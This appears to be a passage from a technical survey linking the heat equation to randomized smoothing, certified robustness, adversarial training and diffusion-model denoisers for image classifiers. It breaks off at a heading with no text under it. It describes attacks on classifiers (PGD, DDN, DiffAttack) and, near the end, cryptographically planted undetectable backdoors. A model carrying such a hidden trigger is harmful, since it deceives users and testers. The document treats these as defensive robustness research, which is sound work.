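The drift can make a score steeper than any Gaussian average. Suppose all inputs of one class sit at −0.5 on a line, all inputs of the other sit at 0.5, and the classes are equally common. At σ = 0.25, the best noise-trained score has a slope of 4 at the midpoint, while a Gaussian average at that noise level has a slope of at most 1.6. A network trained with noise therefore has no certified radius until we also average its scores over noise when we use it.

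### Retraining a network to imitate heat flow

Campbell and colleagues use the link between noise and gradient penalties in reverse. Their method, HeatSmoothing, retrains an existing network with a gradient penalty so that a single forward pass approximates the original network's average output under Gaussian noise.

They start from ∂F/∂t = (σ²/2)ΔF, run from time 0 to time 1, and divide the time into n steps of length h = 1/n. An implicit Euler step finds the next function g from the current one, F_k, by solving

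g − F_k = (hσ²/2) Δg.

The step is implicit because the Laplacian on the right belongs to the unknown function g. Nobody can solve this equation on a grid in 150,528 dimensions, but its solution also minimizes

∫ [ (g − F_k)² + (hσ²/2)‖∇g‖₂² ] dx.

We can check this by adding a small multiple of any function φ to g. The integral then changes at the rate ∫ [2(g − F_k)φ + hσ²∇g·∇φ] dx, and integration by parts turns the second term into −hσ²φΔg. The rate is zero for every φ only if g solves the implicit step. A neural network can minimize this integral by ordinary training, without labels, because the target is the previous network's output.

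For networks with several classes, Campbell and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the squared distance but leave the penalty unchanged. The minimizer then satisfies g − F_k = hσ²Δg, which has twice the intended diffusion. This raises the noise level by a factor of √2, from 0.1 to about 0.14 in their CIFAR-10 experiment. The factor of ½ is not needed to handle several classes, since each class's score separately satisfies the original equation.

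The number of steps also matters. The table shows how much of a ripple survives at σ = 0.25.

| Wavelength | Gaussian average | 5 steps, intended penalty | 5 steps, doubled penalty | 1 step, doubled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 29% | 33% | 13% | 29% |
| 2 | 73% | 74% | 56% | 62% |

Implicit steps remove fine ripples less thoroughly than Gaussian averaging does. Doubling the penalty compensates for this at some wavelengths but smooths too much at others, so the result doesn't match Gaussian averaging at any single noise level.

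The experiments depart further from the equation. The earlier version multiplies the penalty by another 5 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for ImageNet, because the distance term was otherwise too large early in training. Its CIFAR-10 attack results are identical to the later version's, so both probably describe the same networks. Together with the doubling, the factor of 5 gives ten times the intended diffusion, equivalent to σ = 0.32. The later ImageNet experiment takes a single step. It measures the distance between probabilities but penalizes the gradient of the logits, so its minimizer does not satisfy an implicit heat step for either.

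### The missing drift term

The integral above gives every point in input space equal weight, while training averages over data. With the data density ρ inside the integral, the same calculation gives

g − F_k = (hσ²/2) (Δg + ∇log ρ·∇g).

Campbell and colleagues treat ρ as approximately constant, which removes the last term. This is a poor approximation for photographs, because almost every point in the space of possible pictures looks like static and has practically no data near it. As in noisy training, the drift draws scores from the direction where data are denser, but it is half as strong relative to the Laplacian.

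The penalty has no effect where there are no data. If an empty gap separates two classes, a score can jump from 0 to 1 inside the gap without increasing the penalty. Heat flow would immediately turn that jump into a slope. Adding noise to the training images, as the ImageNet experiment did for half of them, extends the penalty to the region the noise reaches around each image but does not make the data density uniform.

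### How well HeatSmoothing works

On ImageNet, retraining for one epoch, a single pass through the training set, gave a top-5 accuracy of 86.1%, the share of images for which the correct class was among the network's five highest scores. Top-5 accuracy was 85.3% for the randomized-smoothing network of Cohen and colleagues and 78.8% for SmoothAdv, the adversarially trained version by Salman and colleagues. HeatSmoothing took 0.011 seconds per image on a graphics processor, compared with 0.093 for randomized smoothing.

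Campbell and colleagues also attacked the networks with two methods. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) also adjusts the attack's size to find the smallest one that works. The table gives the median ℓ2 length of the attacks, where larger is better. On ImageNet, an attack counted as successful only if it pushed the correct class out of the top five.

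| Network | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DDN | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0.74 | 0.45 | 2.68 | 1.21 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.77 | 0.48 | 3.56 | 1.15 |
| HeatSmoothing | 0.77 | 0.54 | 2.76 | 1.07 |

DDN found shorter attacks in every case, so its columns are closer to the true robustness. Measured with DDN, HeatSmoothing was the best of the four on CIFAR-10, though only slightly better than no defence. On ImageNet, it was the worst of the three defences.

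Retraining an adversarially trained ImageNet network with noisy images and a gradient penalty raised its median certified radius from 0.08 to 0.42. Part of this gain may come from the noisy images alone, because the experiment did not separate their effect from that of the penalty.

### Does an approximate average inherit the guarantee?

Campbell and colleagues describe their network as certifiably robust with a single pass, but they calculated its certified radii by sampling. They took the leading class from one pass and classified many noisy copies of the image to estimate that class's probability. On an ordinary processor, certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 13.60 seconds, compared with 13.74 for randomized smoothing. The certificate applies to the retrained network's majority vote over noisy copies, not to its single-pass prediction.

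The constant-slope radius σ√(π/2)·(p_A − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the top two scores, is a bound that needs no sampling. It holds for a true Gaussian average, which a retrained network only approximates.

Even a perfectly executed implicit step does not match Gaussian smoothing closely enough for the radius formula to hold. For a flat boundary, one step with the intended penalty produces a score of 1 − ½exp(−√2 s/σ) at a distance s inside the boundary. The slope of this score at the boundary is 0.71/σ, well above the Gaussian limit of 0.40/σ. With two classes, an input with a score of 0.6 is 0.16σ from the boundary, but the formula gives a radius of 0.25σ. With the doubled penalty, an input with the same score is 0.22σ from the boundary, still less than that radius.

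A guarantee would still hold if we could bound the approximation error. For example, if every score were within 0.05 of the true Gaussian average at every input, we could subtract 0.2 from p_A − p_B and use the same formula. But the training loss measures the fit only at and around the training images, and an attacker searches for inputs where the fit is poor. Bounding the error at every input is about as hard as certifying the network directly.

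### Noise inside the network

A residual network, or ResNet, changes its input through a long series of small corrections, x_(l+1) = x_l + b(x_l), and then applies a simple linear classifier. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *ResNets Ensemble via the Feynman-Kac Formalism to Improve Natural and Robust Accuracies*, treat the layers as steps in time. With many small steps, each input follows a smooth path, and the network's score u satisfies the transport equation

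∂u/∂t + b·∇u = 0.

This equation moves scores around without averaging them. If b is complicated, two nearby inputs can end up far apart, so their scores can differ sharply.

To introduce averaging, they add Gaussian noise after every correction. Each input now follows a random path, and by a classical result, the Feynman–Kac formula, the average score over all such paths solves

∂u/∂t + b·∇u + ½σ²Δu = 0,

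starting from the linear classifier's scores at the last layer and working back to the input. The extra term is the heat equation's Laplacian. In practice they average the outputs of a few noisy networks that they train together, and set the noise in proportion to the spread of each layer's output.

Their CIFAR-10 tests show how little this noise does alone. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255. A noisy 20-layer network with ordinary training classified 0% of attacked images correctly, and an ensemble of five got 0.03%. With adversarial training the results were very different:

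| Adversarially trained network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One network, no noise | 75.1% | 46.0% |
| One network, with noise | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| Five networks, with noise | 82.5% | 51.5% |
| Best combination of larger networks | 85.6% | 57.9% |

Most of the robustness came from adversarial training, with noise adding about three percentage points to a single network.

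Their theorems don't give a radius either. One bounds how much the equation's solution can change, but leaves a constant and an exponent unspecified. The other bounds the solution's slope by e^(γ−σ²) times a quantity at least as large as the starting slope, where γ measures how strongly the corrections stretch distances. The proof requires γ ≥ σ², so this bound is never smaller than the starting slope.

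If noise is added after an early layer, that layer can magnify a tiny change to the input until it is larger than the noise. Randomized smoothing avoids this by adding all its noise to the input, so the bound on the smoothed classifier's slope holds whatever the network does afterwards.

In the axiomatic paper discussed earlier, Wang and colleagues analyse the case in which the network's transport and the diffusion happen separately. They derive a radius of σ(p_A − p_B)/√(2d), which shrinks as the dimension d grows. The dependence on d comes from the proof. In their notation the diffusion has a noise level of √2σ, so the ordinary slope bound gives a radius of √π·σ(p_A − p_B), about 139 times as large for a CIFAR-10 image.

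They also train a network to follow the heat equation by giving it diffusion time as an extra input and penalizing any difference between ∂u/∂t and σ²Δu. They estimate the Laplacian by comparing the score at x with the scores at x + 0.1z and x − 0.1z, where z is a standard Gaussian draw. For a CIFAR-10 image, 0.1z typically has length 5.5, so this compares the image with two noisy copies at a noise level of 0.1 rather than measuring curvature close to the image.

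On CIFAR-10, this training reduced clean accuracy from 95.2% to 88.5% and raised accuracy from 0% to 17.6% under AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks with the same limit of 8 levels. A stronger penalty gave 80.3% clean accuracy and 23.9% under AutoAttack. Training included no attacks, so the penalty has some effect, but ordinary adversarial training protects far better.

The training objective also has conflicting requirements. The network must keep the correct label at every training image for all diffusion times, but heat flow normally changes the score everywhere. In two or more dimensions, holding isolated points at a fixed temperature has no effect on the heat around them, because a Brownian path almost never hits a given point. An exact solution would therefore be the ordinary heat flow with a spike at each training image, but the network learns a compromise between the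 requirements instead.

Wang, Bao and Shi (2024), in *Convection-Diffusion Equation*, extend the framework and build a network in which scores diffuse between data points. After a short ResNet has scored every example, each score moves towards those of similar examples:

uᵢ → uᵢ − σ² Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ),

where the weight wᵢⱼ is larger for more similar examples. When the weights come from a narrow Gaussian and the examples are numerous, this sum approximates a multiple of Δu + 2∇log ρ·∇u, the same combination that appears in noisy training. Diffusion raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.4% in classifying prostate cancers as primary or metastatic, with only 20 labelled patients for training. This is useful when labels are scarce, but the experiments did not include adversarial attacks, and averaging over other examples gives no guarantee for a changed input.

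### Adversarial training as a perimeter penalty

Adversarial training replaces each training input with the most damaging version an attacker could make from it, within a distance ε. With two classes, an input then counts as an error in either of two cases: the classifier gets it wrong, or the classifier gets it right but the other class's region is less than ε away. The adversarial error is therefore

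ordinary error + share of correctly classified inputs within ε of the boundary.

For small ε, the inputs in the second term lie in a thin strip along the boundary. This strip contains a share of the data equal to about ε∫ρ dS, where the integral runs over the boundary and ρ is the data density. The integral is a weighted perimeter, in which parts of the boundary that pass through denser data count more. Bungert and colleagues recount that an exact version holds for every ε, with a perimeter defined by the strip itself.

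Without an attacker, the best classifier is the Bayes classifier, which predicts the more probable class at every input. García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, ask how the best boundary moves as ε increases from zero. On a line, suppose class 1 lies to the left of the boundary b and class 0 to the right. Let p₁ and p₀ be the densities of the two classes, each scaled by how common the class is. The best boundary satisfies

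p₁(b − ε) = p₀(b + ε).

Moving the boundary slightly to the right protects the class-1 inputs at b − ε but exposes the class-0 inputs at b + ε. These effects cancel at the optimum.

In higher dimensions, let ν be the unit vector pointing out of the region for class 1, and H the mean curvature. With these conventions, their formula for the outward speed at ε = 0 is

V = −(ρH + ∇ρ·ν) / ((∇p₀ − ∇p₁)·ν).

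The curvature term shortens the boundary, and the density term moves it towards regions with less data. The denominator measures how sharply one class changes to the other, so the boundary moves most where that change is gradual. García Trillos and Murray prove that the equation gives the best classifier for small ε in one dimension, under mild conditions. In higher dimensions, their proof assumes that a sufficiently smooth solution exists.

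To see how this differs from the other methods, suppose 80% of inputs come from a bell curve centred on −1 and 20% from one centred on 1, both with standard deviation 1. The table compares the boundaries at a noise level or attack size of 0.5.

| Method | Boundary | Rare class classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0.69 | 62% |
| Gaussian smoothing of the Bayes classifier | 0.69 | 62% |
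| Best classifier after noisy training | 0.87 | 55% |
| Best classifier after adversarial training | 1.39 | 35% |

Gaussian smoothing doesn't move the decision boundary, because the boundary is flat. Training with noise and adversarial training both move it into the rare class, where fewer inputs lie close to it. Adversarial training moves it past the centre of the rare class, so the classifier gets most of that class's inputs wrong even without an attack.

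### A curvature flow weighted by data

García Trillos and Murray describe only the start of the motion. Bungert and colleagues follow it for longer by turning adversarial training into a sequence of small steps. They begin with the Bayes classifier's region A₀. At each step they choose the next region A to minimize the weighted perimeter for attacks of size ε plus a penalty for every input that changes label. The penalty is the input's distance from the previous boundary, divided by ε.

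The scheme depends on this distance factor, which standard adversarial training lacks. With uniform data, moving a piece of boundary inward by a small distance s reduces the perimeter by about sH per unit area. If every changed label carried the same penalty 1/ε, the total penalty would be s/ε. For small ε, this exceeds the reduction in perimeter for any s, so the boundary would never move. With the distance factor, the penalty is s²/(2ε), and the best choice is s = εH. If each step counts as a time of ε, the boundary moves inward at speed H, as in mean curvature flow.

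Including the density gives an outward speed of

V = −H − ∇log ρ·ν.

Bungert and colleagues prove that the regions converge to this weighted mean curvature flow as ε goes to zero. García Trillos and Murray's formula contains the same combination of terms, multiplied by ρ and divided by the sharpness of the transition.

For a hard classifier and small noise, Gaussian smoothing initially moves the boundary at speed −H, whatever the data. The equation behind HeatSmoothing, with its drift term restored, gives an initial speed of −H − ∇log ρ·ν, the same as in the adversarial scheme. A gradient penalty averaged over data and a sequence of weak attacks therefore initially move a sharp boundary in the same way. As diffusion continues, distant parts of the boundary start to affect one another, and the two motions diverge.

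The difference between the two speeds can be large. Where the data density doubles over a distance of 0.1, ∇log ρ is about 6.9. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, a sphere with a mean curvature of 6.9 has a radius of about 445. Near such a boundary, the density gradient could easily cancel or reverse the effect of curvature.

The convergence theorem covers two classes in a bounded, convex domain, with smooth densities and data everywhere. The Bayes region must have a smooth boundary that stays away from the edge of the domain. The result holds only until the first singularity, such as a region vanishing or a narrow neck pinching off.

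The flow also assumes that each step finds the best region among all possible shapes, and it describes the limit as the attack size goes to zero. Standard training of a neural network violates all of these assumptions. It adjusts a limited set of parameters to reduce a smooth loss on a finite set of images, usually with attacks of one fixed size and no distance factor. The attacks are often measured in the ℓ∞ norm, for which the limiting perimeter would also depend on the boundary's direction. With finitely many images, many boundaries may lie more than ε from every image, and the perimeter penalty is zero for all of them. Which of these boundaries a network learns depends on its architecture and training, which the flow does not account for.

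## How are denoisers and diffusion models related to smoothing?

Randomized smoothing needs a base classifier that can label noisy images. We can train one on noisy images, or clean each noisy copy with a denoiser and then run an ordinary classifier on the result. A denoiser is a model that estimates the clean input from a noisy one. The best denoisers come from diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures. The heat equation applies to these models too, but it describes how the density of the images spreads rather than how a classifier's scores spread.

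### One operator, two uses

Let p be the density of clean images in input space. If we add Gaussian noise to every image, the noisy images have density P_t p, where P_t is the same averaging operator that turns a base score F into a smoothed score. A diffusion model's forward process adds Gaussian noise at many levels, until nothing of the image remains.

We can move P_t from the score to the density without changing the overall average:

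∫ (P_t F)(x) p(x) dx = ∫ F(y) (P_t p)(y) dy.

To prove this, we can write both sides as the double integral of F(y)·K(x − y, t)·p(x), where K is the Gaussian weight. Both sides have the same integrand because K has the same value for x − y as for y − x, and we can integrate over x and y in either order because the integrand is never negative.

We can apply the identity to each class, using only the images that belong to it, and add up the results. For a hard classifier, this shows that the base classifier's accuracy on single noisy images equals the average smoothed score of the correct class on clean images.

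The smoothed classifier's accuracy can be higher or lower than the base classifier's accuracy on noisy images, because it depends on how many images give the correct class the highest smoothed score. If the base classifier's accuracy on noisy images is a, the share of images whose correct class has a smoothed score of at least q lies between (a − q)/(1 − q) and a/q. Certifying a radius of σ requires a score of at least 0.84. If a is 90%, certified accuracy at that radius can be anywhere from 37% to 100%. If a is 60%, it can be at most 71%.

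### Models that shrink the image

Many diffusion models shrink the image as they add noise, so that pixel values stay in a fixed range. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, write the noisy image as

√α · x + √(1 − α) · ε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the process runs. Dividing by √α gives x plus noise of variance

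σ² = (1 − α)/α.

The density of the images solves the plain heat equation only after the division, which undoes their movement towards the origin. The diffusion time is then t = (1 − α)/(2α).

Diffusion models usually expect pixel values from −1 to 1, while papers on smoothing measure σ and the radius on a scale from 0 to 1. Converting to the wider scale doubles σ, so 0.25 becomes 0.5, which corresponds to α = 0.8. A radius calculated on the wider scale must be halved to convert it back.

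### Tweedie's formula

Many clean images could have produced a given noisy image y. The guess with the smallest average squared error is their mean, weighted by how likely each is given y. Tweedie's formula gives this mean in terms of the density of noisy images alone.

Since (P_t p)(y) is the integral of p(x)·K(y − x, t), differentiating with respect to y gives

∇(P_t p)(y) = ∫ p(x) · K(y − x, t) · (x − y)/σ² dx.

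Dividing by (P_t p)(y) turns the right-hand side into an average over the clean images that could have produced y:

∇log(P_t p)(y) = (E[x | y] − y)/σ².

Rearranging gives the best denoiser,

D(y) = E[x | y] = y + σ² ∇log(P_t p)(y).

The denoiser moves a noisy image in the direction in which the log density of noisy images, log(P_t p), increases fastest. Diffusion models learn this gradient without calculating the density. During training, the network receives a noisy image and predicts the noise, and the prediction with the smallest mean squared error is −σ∇log(P_t p).

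The drift term in noisy training contains the same gradient, so it pulls scores towards those near the denoised image.

A denoiser can also magnify small changes. In the earlier example with clean inputs at −0.5 and 0.5 on a line and σ = 0.25, the best denoiser is D(y) = 0.5·tanh(8y). It moves an input at 0.1 to 0.33 and one at −0.1 to −0.33, so the distance between them grows from 0.2 to 0.66.

### Why the reverse process is stable

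A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. This looks like running the heat equation backward, which magnifies small errors without limit. The model avoids this problem because it uses information about every noise level in between.

Let p_t = P_t p. Since ∇p_t = p_t∇log p_t, the heat equation for the density becomes

∂p_t/∂t = ∇·(p_t ∇log p_t).

This is the equation for a cloud of points that each move with velocity −∇log p_t. The cloud spreads exactly as it would if every point moved randomly. To reverse the spreading, we move the points back along the same paths. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) uses this deterministic version, called the probability flow. A random version doubles the gradient term and adds fresh noise at each step.

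Both versions need ∇log p_t at every noise level, and the model learned these gradients from clean training images. The fine detail in the finished picture comes from what the model learned about pictures in general. Running the heat equation backward would instead require recovering that detail from tiny differences in p_t.

The reverse process also acts on images, not on the classifier. If the random version is exact, it ends at a clean image drawn from those that could have produced y. The base classifier's expected score on that image is

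E[F(x) | y] = P_t(pF)(y) / P_t p(y).

Adding noise and then reversing it averages the base classifier's scores, F, twice and does not restore the original scores. The result is another weighted average of F, so changing F by at most 0.1 everywhere changes the result by at most 0.1. Recovering F from its smoothed scores has no such limit, and a small error in the smoothed scores can become a much larger error in F.

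### Putting a denoiser before the classifier

Let G be an ordinary classifier and D a denoiser. If we add noise to the input, denoise it and then classify it, the base classifier is the composition

F(y) = G(D(y)).

The smoothed score P_t F solves the heat equation with this new starting function. The robustness guarantee requires only that F lies between 0 and 1, so the formula for the radius is the same for any denoiser D. A poor denoiser makes the radii smaller or the labels wrong, but the guarantee still holds. If the denoiser uses random numbers, F is the average score over them, and the votes remain valid as long as each noisy copy gets its own random numbers.

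We must add the noise before denoising. If we denoise the input first and add noise afterwards, the guarantee covers only changes to the denoised image. But an attacker changes the original input, and the denoiser may magnify that change.

The denoiser must also have access only to the noisy copy of the input. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) relaxes this rule by using several noisy copies to guide a multi-step denoiser, and draws on differential privacy to keep the certificate. Each extra copy adds information about the input. Two copies with σ = 0.5 contain as much as one with σ = 0.35, so the guarantee must use σ = 0.35.

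Hadi Salman and co-authors introduced this design in 2020 and called it denoised smoothing. They trained their own denoisers and placed them in front of existing classifiers, which could then be certified without retraining. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the denoisers worked better when they were trained to keep the classifier's prediction unchanged instead of to minimize squared error. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 33% on ImageNet and 41% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 49% and 43% that Cohen and colleagues had reached by training the classifier on noise.

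### Diffusion models as one-step denoisers

Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model. They found the diffusion step whose noise matches σ, rescaled the noisy image and ran the diffusion model once. On ImageNet, they combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 305 million that was 88.6% accurate on clean images. With σ = 0.25 and no further training, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5.

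The advantage disappeared at large radii. At a radius of 3, the diffusion-based method's certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. The paper's explanation is that with so much noise, the diffusion model tends to fill in features of a different object.

On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the base classifier, including the denoiser, was right on about 72% of single noisy images. The smoothed classifier's vote was right on 77% of images, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 53.4%. Under the inequality above, certified accuracy could have been as high as 86%, but many images had a correct-class score too low for that radius.

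One denoising step worked better than the usual sequence of many random steps. Its output is blurry because it is an average of many possible clean images. Taking many steps gives a sharp image, but may add details that were not in the original.

The example with clean inputs at −0.5 and 0.5 shows why this can hurt accuracy even when the diffusion model is perfect. With σ = 0.5 and a clean input of 0.5, the noisy input falls below zero 16% of the time, and the one-step denoiser then gives a negative result and the wrong class. The exact random reverse process ends at −0.5 about 22% of the time, because it draws an answer in proportion to its probability instead of choosing the more likely one.

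The probability flow adds no fresh noise. In the example, it never crosses zero, so it also errs 16% of the time. Carlini and colleagues tested a deterministic sampler of this kind on CIFAR-10, with 35 runs of the diffusion model per image. At σ = 1.0, it raised one classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but a stronger classifier's only from 50.8% to 54.0%. Using it for certification would multiply the computation needed for denoising by 35.

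They also tested why a diffusion model denoises better than a network trained for one noise level. For images with σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only at that level, 68.1% with one trained at three levels, and 72.3% with one trained on the full range. Training at other noise levels evidently helps the model, even though it runs at only one.

### Repairing the denoiser's errors

If the diffusion model predicts noise ε̂ when the true noise is ε, the denoised image is

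x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The classifier therefore receives an image with an error that its training images did not have. Carlini and colleagues reduced the effect of this error by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without extra data, fine-tuning raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%, close to the 65.5% reached by a fine-tuned classifier with a larger training set.

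Hedayatnia and colleagues draw random noise, adjust it to make the classifier's loss as large as possible after denoising, and fine-tune on the resulting images. With the same CIFAR-10 network, this gave a certified accuracy of 62.8% at radius 0.5, compared with 57.0% after fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images.

Other methods use more computation on each noisy copy. DensePure, by Xiao and colleagues, runs a many-step reverse process several times on the same noisy copy and takes a majority vote. If a noisy image is 70% likely to be a cat, a single run gives a cat 70% of the time, and the majority of five runs gives a cat 84% of the time. Lei and colleagues found that increasing the runs from one to five raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 57.0% to 64.6%. With five runs, certifying one image took 52 minutes. In their test, one-step denoising reached 61.0% and took under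 four minutes per image.

*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) runs the classifier more often than the denoiser, because classifying is much faster. On ImageNet, denoising 10,000 noisy copies took 553 seconds, while classifying them took 11. DiffSmooth denoises each copy once, makes several versions of the result by adding a second, smaller dose of noise, and averages the scores that a noise-trained classifier gives them. The class with the highest average score counts as one vote. The variances of the two doses do not add, because the denoiser comes between them, and the certificate depends only on the first dose.

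DiffSmooth raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 42.8% to 59.2%. On ImageNet, the paper reports 48.2% at radius 1.0 and 53.0% at radius 1.5, but certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so at least one figure must be wrong. Lei and colleagues reran the method and obtained 36.4% and 28.2% at those radii.

### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

A diffusion model can also classify images directly if it can denoise for a chosen class. We add noise to the image, denoise it with the model once for each class, such as cat or dog, and pick the class with the smallest reconstruction error. The errors summed over many noise levels give a lower bound on how probable the image is within each class. Bayes' rule turns these bounds into class scores.

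*Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how steep these scores can be. The reconstruction errors already average over Gaussian noise, so the argument for smoothed scores applies here too. The resulting certificate is weak. It can never guarantee a radius above 0.39, and the average radius in the paper's tests was 0.156.

They obtained larger radii by adding randomized smoothing on top, which required a diffusion classifier for images that are already noisy. This classifier uses only noise levels above the image's own and compares the ordinary denoised image with the denoised image for each class.

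This design uses the Gaussian operator in both ways. As in noisy training, the ideal score for a noisy image is the spread-out density of the class divided by the spread-out density of all images. The diffusion model approximates these densities, and smoothing then applies P_t again, to their ratio.

With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.2% at radius 0.25 and 70.7% at radius 0.5, without extra training data. But the calculation runs the diffusion model 100 million times per image, once for each combination of 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes. A version with 100 noise levels needs less computation, and its certified accuracy was 80.7% at radius 0.25. For ImageNet, Chen and colleagues reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels and quickly ruled out most of the 1,000 classes. With 1,000 noisy copies, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 38.3%, compared with 26.6%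 for the method of Cohen and colleagues at the same resolution.

### Purification without a certificate

DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the same parts without the vote. It adds some noise to a possibly attacked image, removes the noise with a diffusion model and classifies the result. The noise is meant to mask the adversarial change so that the diffusion model removes both.

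Since DiffPure uses a single random draw, its chance of returning a class is that class's smoothed score. By the usual bound, an ℓ2 attack of length r therefore cannot reduce a probability of p below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). A common test on CIFAR-10 allows changes of up to 8 levels in every colour value, which can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. At σ = 0.25, the bound would allow such a change to reduce a probability of 0.95 to less than one in ten million. Any robustness against these attacks has to be measured, and a weak attack can overstate it.

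Attacking a purifier is difficult because its output is random and the attacker must calculate gradients through many denoising steps, so a weak attack can make a purifier look safe. Kang, Song and Li designed DiffAttack to break diffusion-based purification, and Lee and Kim re-examined how researchers test such defences. Both found less robustness than earlier tests had suggested. Chen and colleagues cite this work as evidence that purification usually leaves part of the adversarial change, which can still mislead the classifier.

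### Certified accuracy since 2019

The table gives certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Every method in it counts votes under Gaussian noise with the same σ for every input.

| Dataset | Method | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Noisy copies per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 0.25 | 49% | 100,000 |
| ImageNet | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 0.25 | 71.1% | 10,000 |
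| ImageNet | Lei and colleagues, 2025 | best of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 64.0% | 100,000 |
| ImageNet | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 0.5 | 74% | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 0.25 | 43% | 100,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 0.25 | 65.5% | 100,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Chen and colleagues, 2024 | 0.25 | 70.7% | 10,000, with 10,000 diffusion-model runs each |

The formula for the radius has not changed since 2019, so these gains come from better base classifiers. The choice of classifier alone makes a large difference. Lei and colleagues repeated Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet experiment with a smaller classifier and got a certified accuracy of 61.0% instead of 71.1%.

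The ImageNet result of 74% comes from only 100 images, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points. It is therefore not clearly better than the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images. The evidence for an improvement is stronger at a radius of 1.0, where Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 64%, compared with 54.3% in 2022. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which varies the noise level between inputs, reached 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1.0.

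*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figure from 2026, 81.1% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, using a network trained without noise. The method approximates the network by a linear function near the clean image, estimates how its outputs would vary under noise, and samples from that estimate instead of running the network on noisy copies. The confidence limit covers the sampling error but not the error of the approximation, so the figure does not belong in the table.

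That error appears to be very large. At σ = 0.5, noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are typically at a distance of 28 from the original, much too far for a linear approximation near the original to be reliable. In the same comparison, counting real votes for a network trained without noise gave a certified accuracy of 0.8%. If the approximate limits had been valid for that network, the correct class would have won the real vote by a wide margin for most images.

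Lin and colleagues also list 78.4% for UCAN, a 2025 method by Hong and colleagues. UCAN adds different amounts of noise to different coordinates, so its certificate does not follow from the ordinary heat equation.

Sampling still takes the most computation. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images with 100,000 noisy copies each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Lei and colleagues reduce the time by combining the denoiser and the classifier in one network. They train it to represent an image the same way at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tune it to predict the class directly from a noisy image. With 10,000 noisy copies, their standard model certified an ImageNet photograph in 6 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 52 seconds for a separate diffusion model and classifier. Its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 62.6%, compared with 61.0%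 for the slower system.

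## What does heat flow reveal about the original classifier's adversarial examples?

A certified radius applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the base classifier can have adversarial examples well within that radius. But the smoothed score averages the base classifier's outputs, so we may be able to use it to learn something about where the base classifier fails.

Fix an image x, and call a nearby input an error if the base classifier does not give it x's correct label. Let D be the distance from x to the nearest error, and let u(x, t) now be the smoothed score of the errors, which is the share of noisy copies of x that the base classifier gets wrong. We want to know what we can infer about D from u.

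### What a noise average misses

Suppose the inputs have 100 coordinates, the noise level is σ = 1, and the base classifier misclassifies every input within a distance of 1 of x and no others. The noise typically has length of about 10, and the chance that a noisy copy lands within 1 of x is about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁰. If we sample 100,000 noisy copies, all of them will almost certainly receive the correct label, and the usual sampling procedure will give a certified radius of 3.8. The smoothed classifier is robust within that radius, even though the base classifier gets x and all its close neighbours wrong.

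With larger inputs, the noise average depends even less on the base classifier's behavior near the image. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.25, a noisy sample lands within distance 0.5 of the image with probability about 10⁻³⁷⁶⁸. If two base classifiers differ only inside that ball, their smoothed scores at the image agree to more than 3,700 decimal places, even if one has no adversarial examples in the ball and the other has them in every direction.

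Someone could also create such errors on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptography to build classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that lets an attacker control the answer by changing the input slightly. The backdoored classifier is as accurate as the original and behaves differently only on a sparse set of inputs, so ordinary testing does not find the flaw. They also proposed using randomized smoothing to "immunize" a classifier while it is in use. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) reports a working backdoor of this kind, but its experiments did not include the smoothing defence.

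### Reading distance from a little heat

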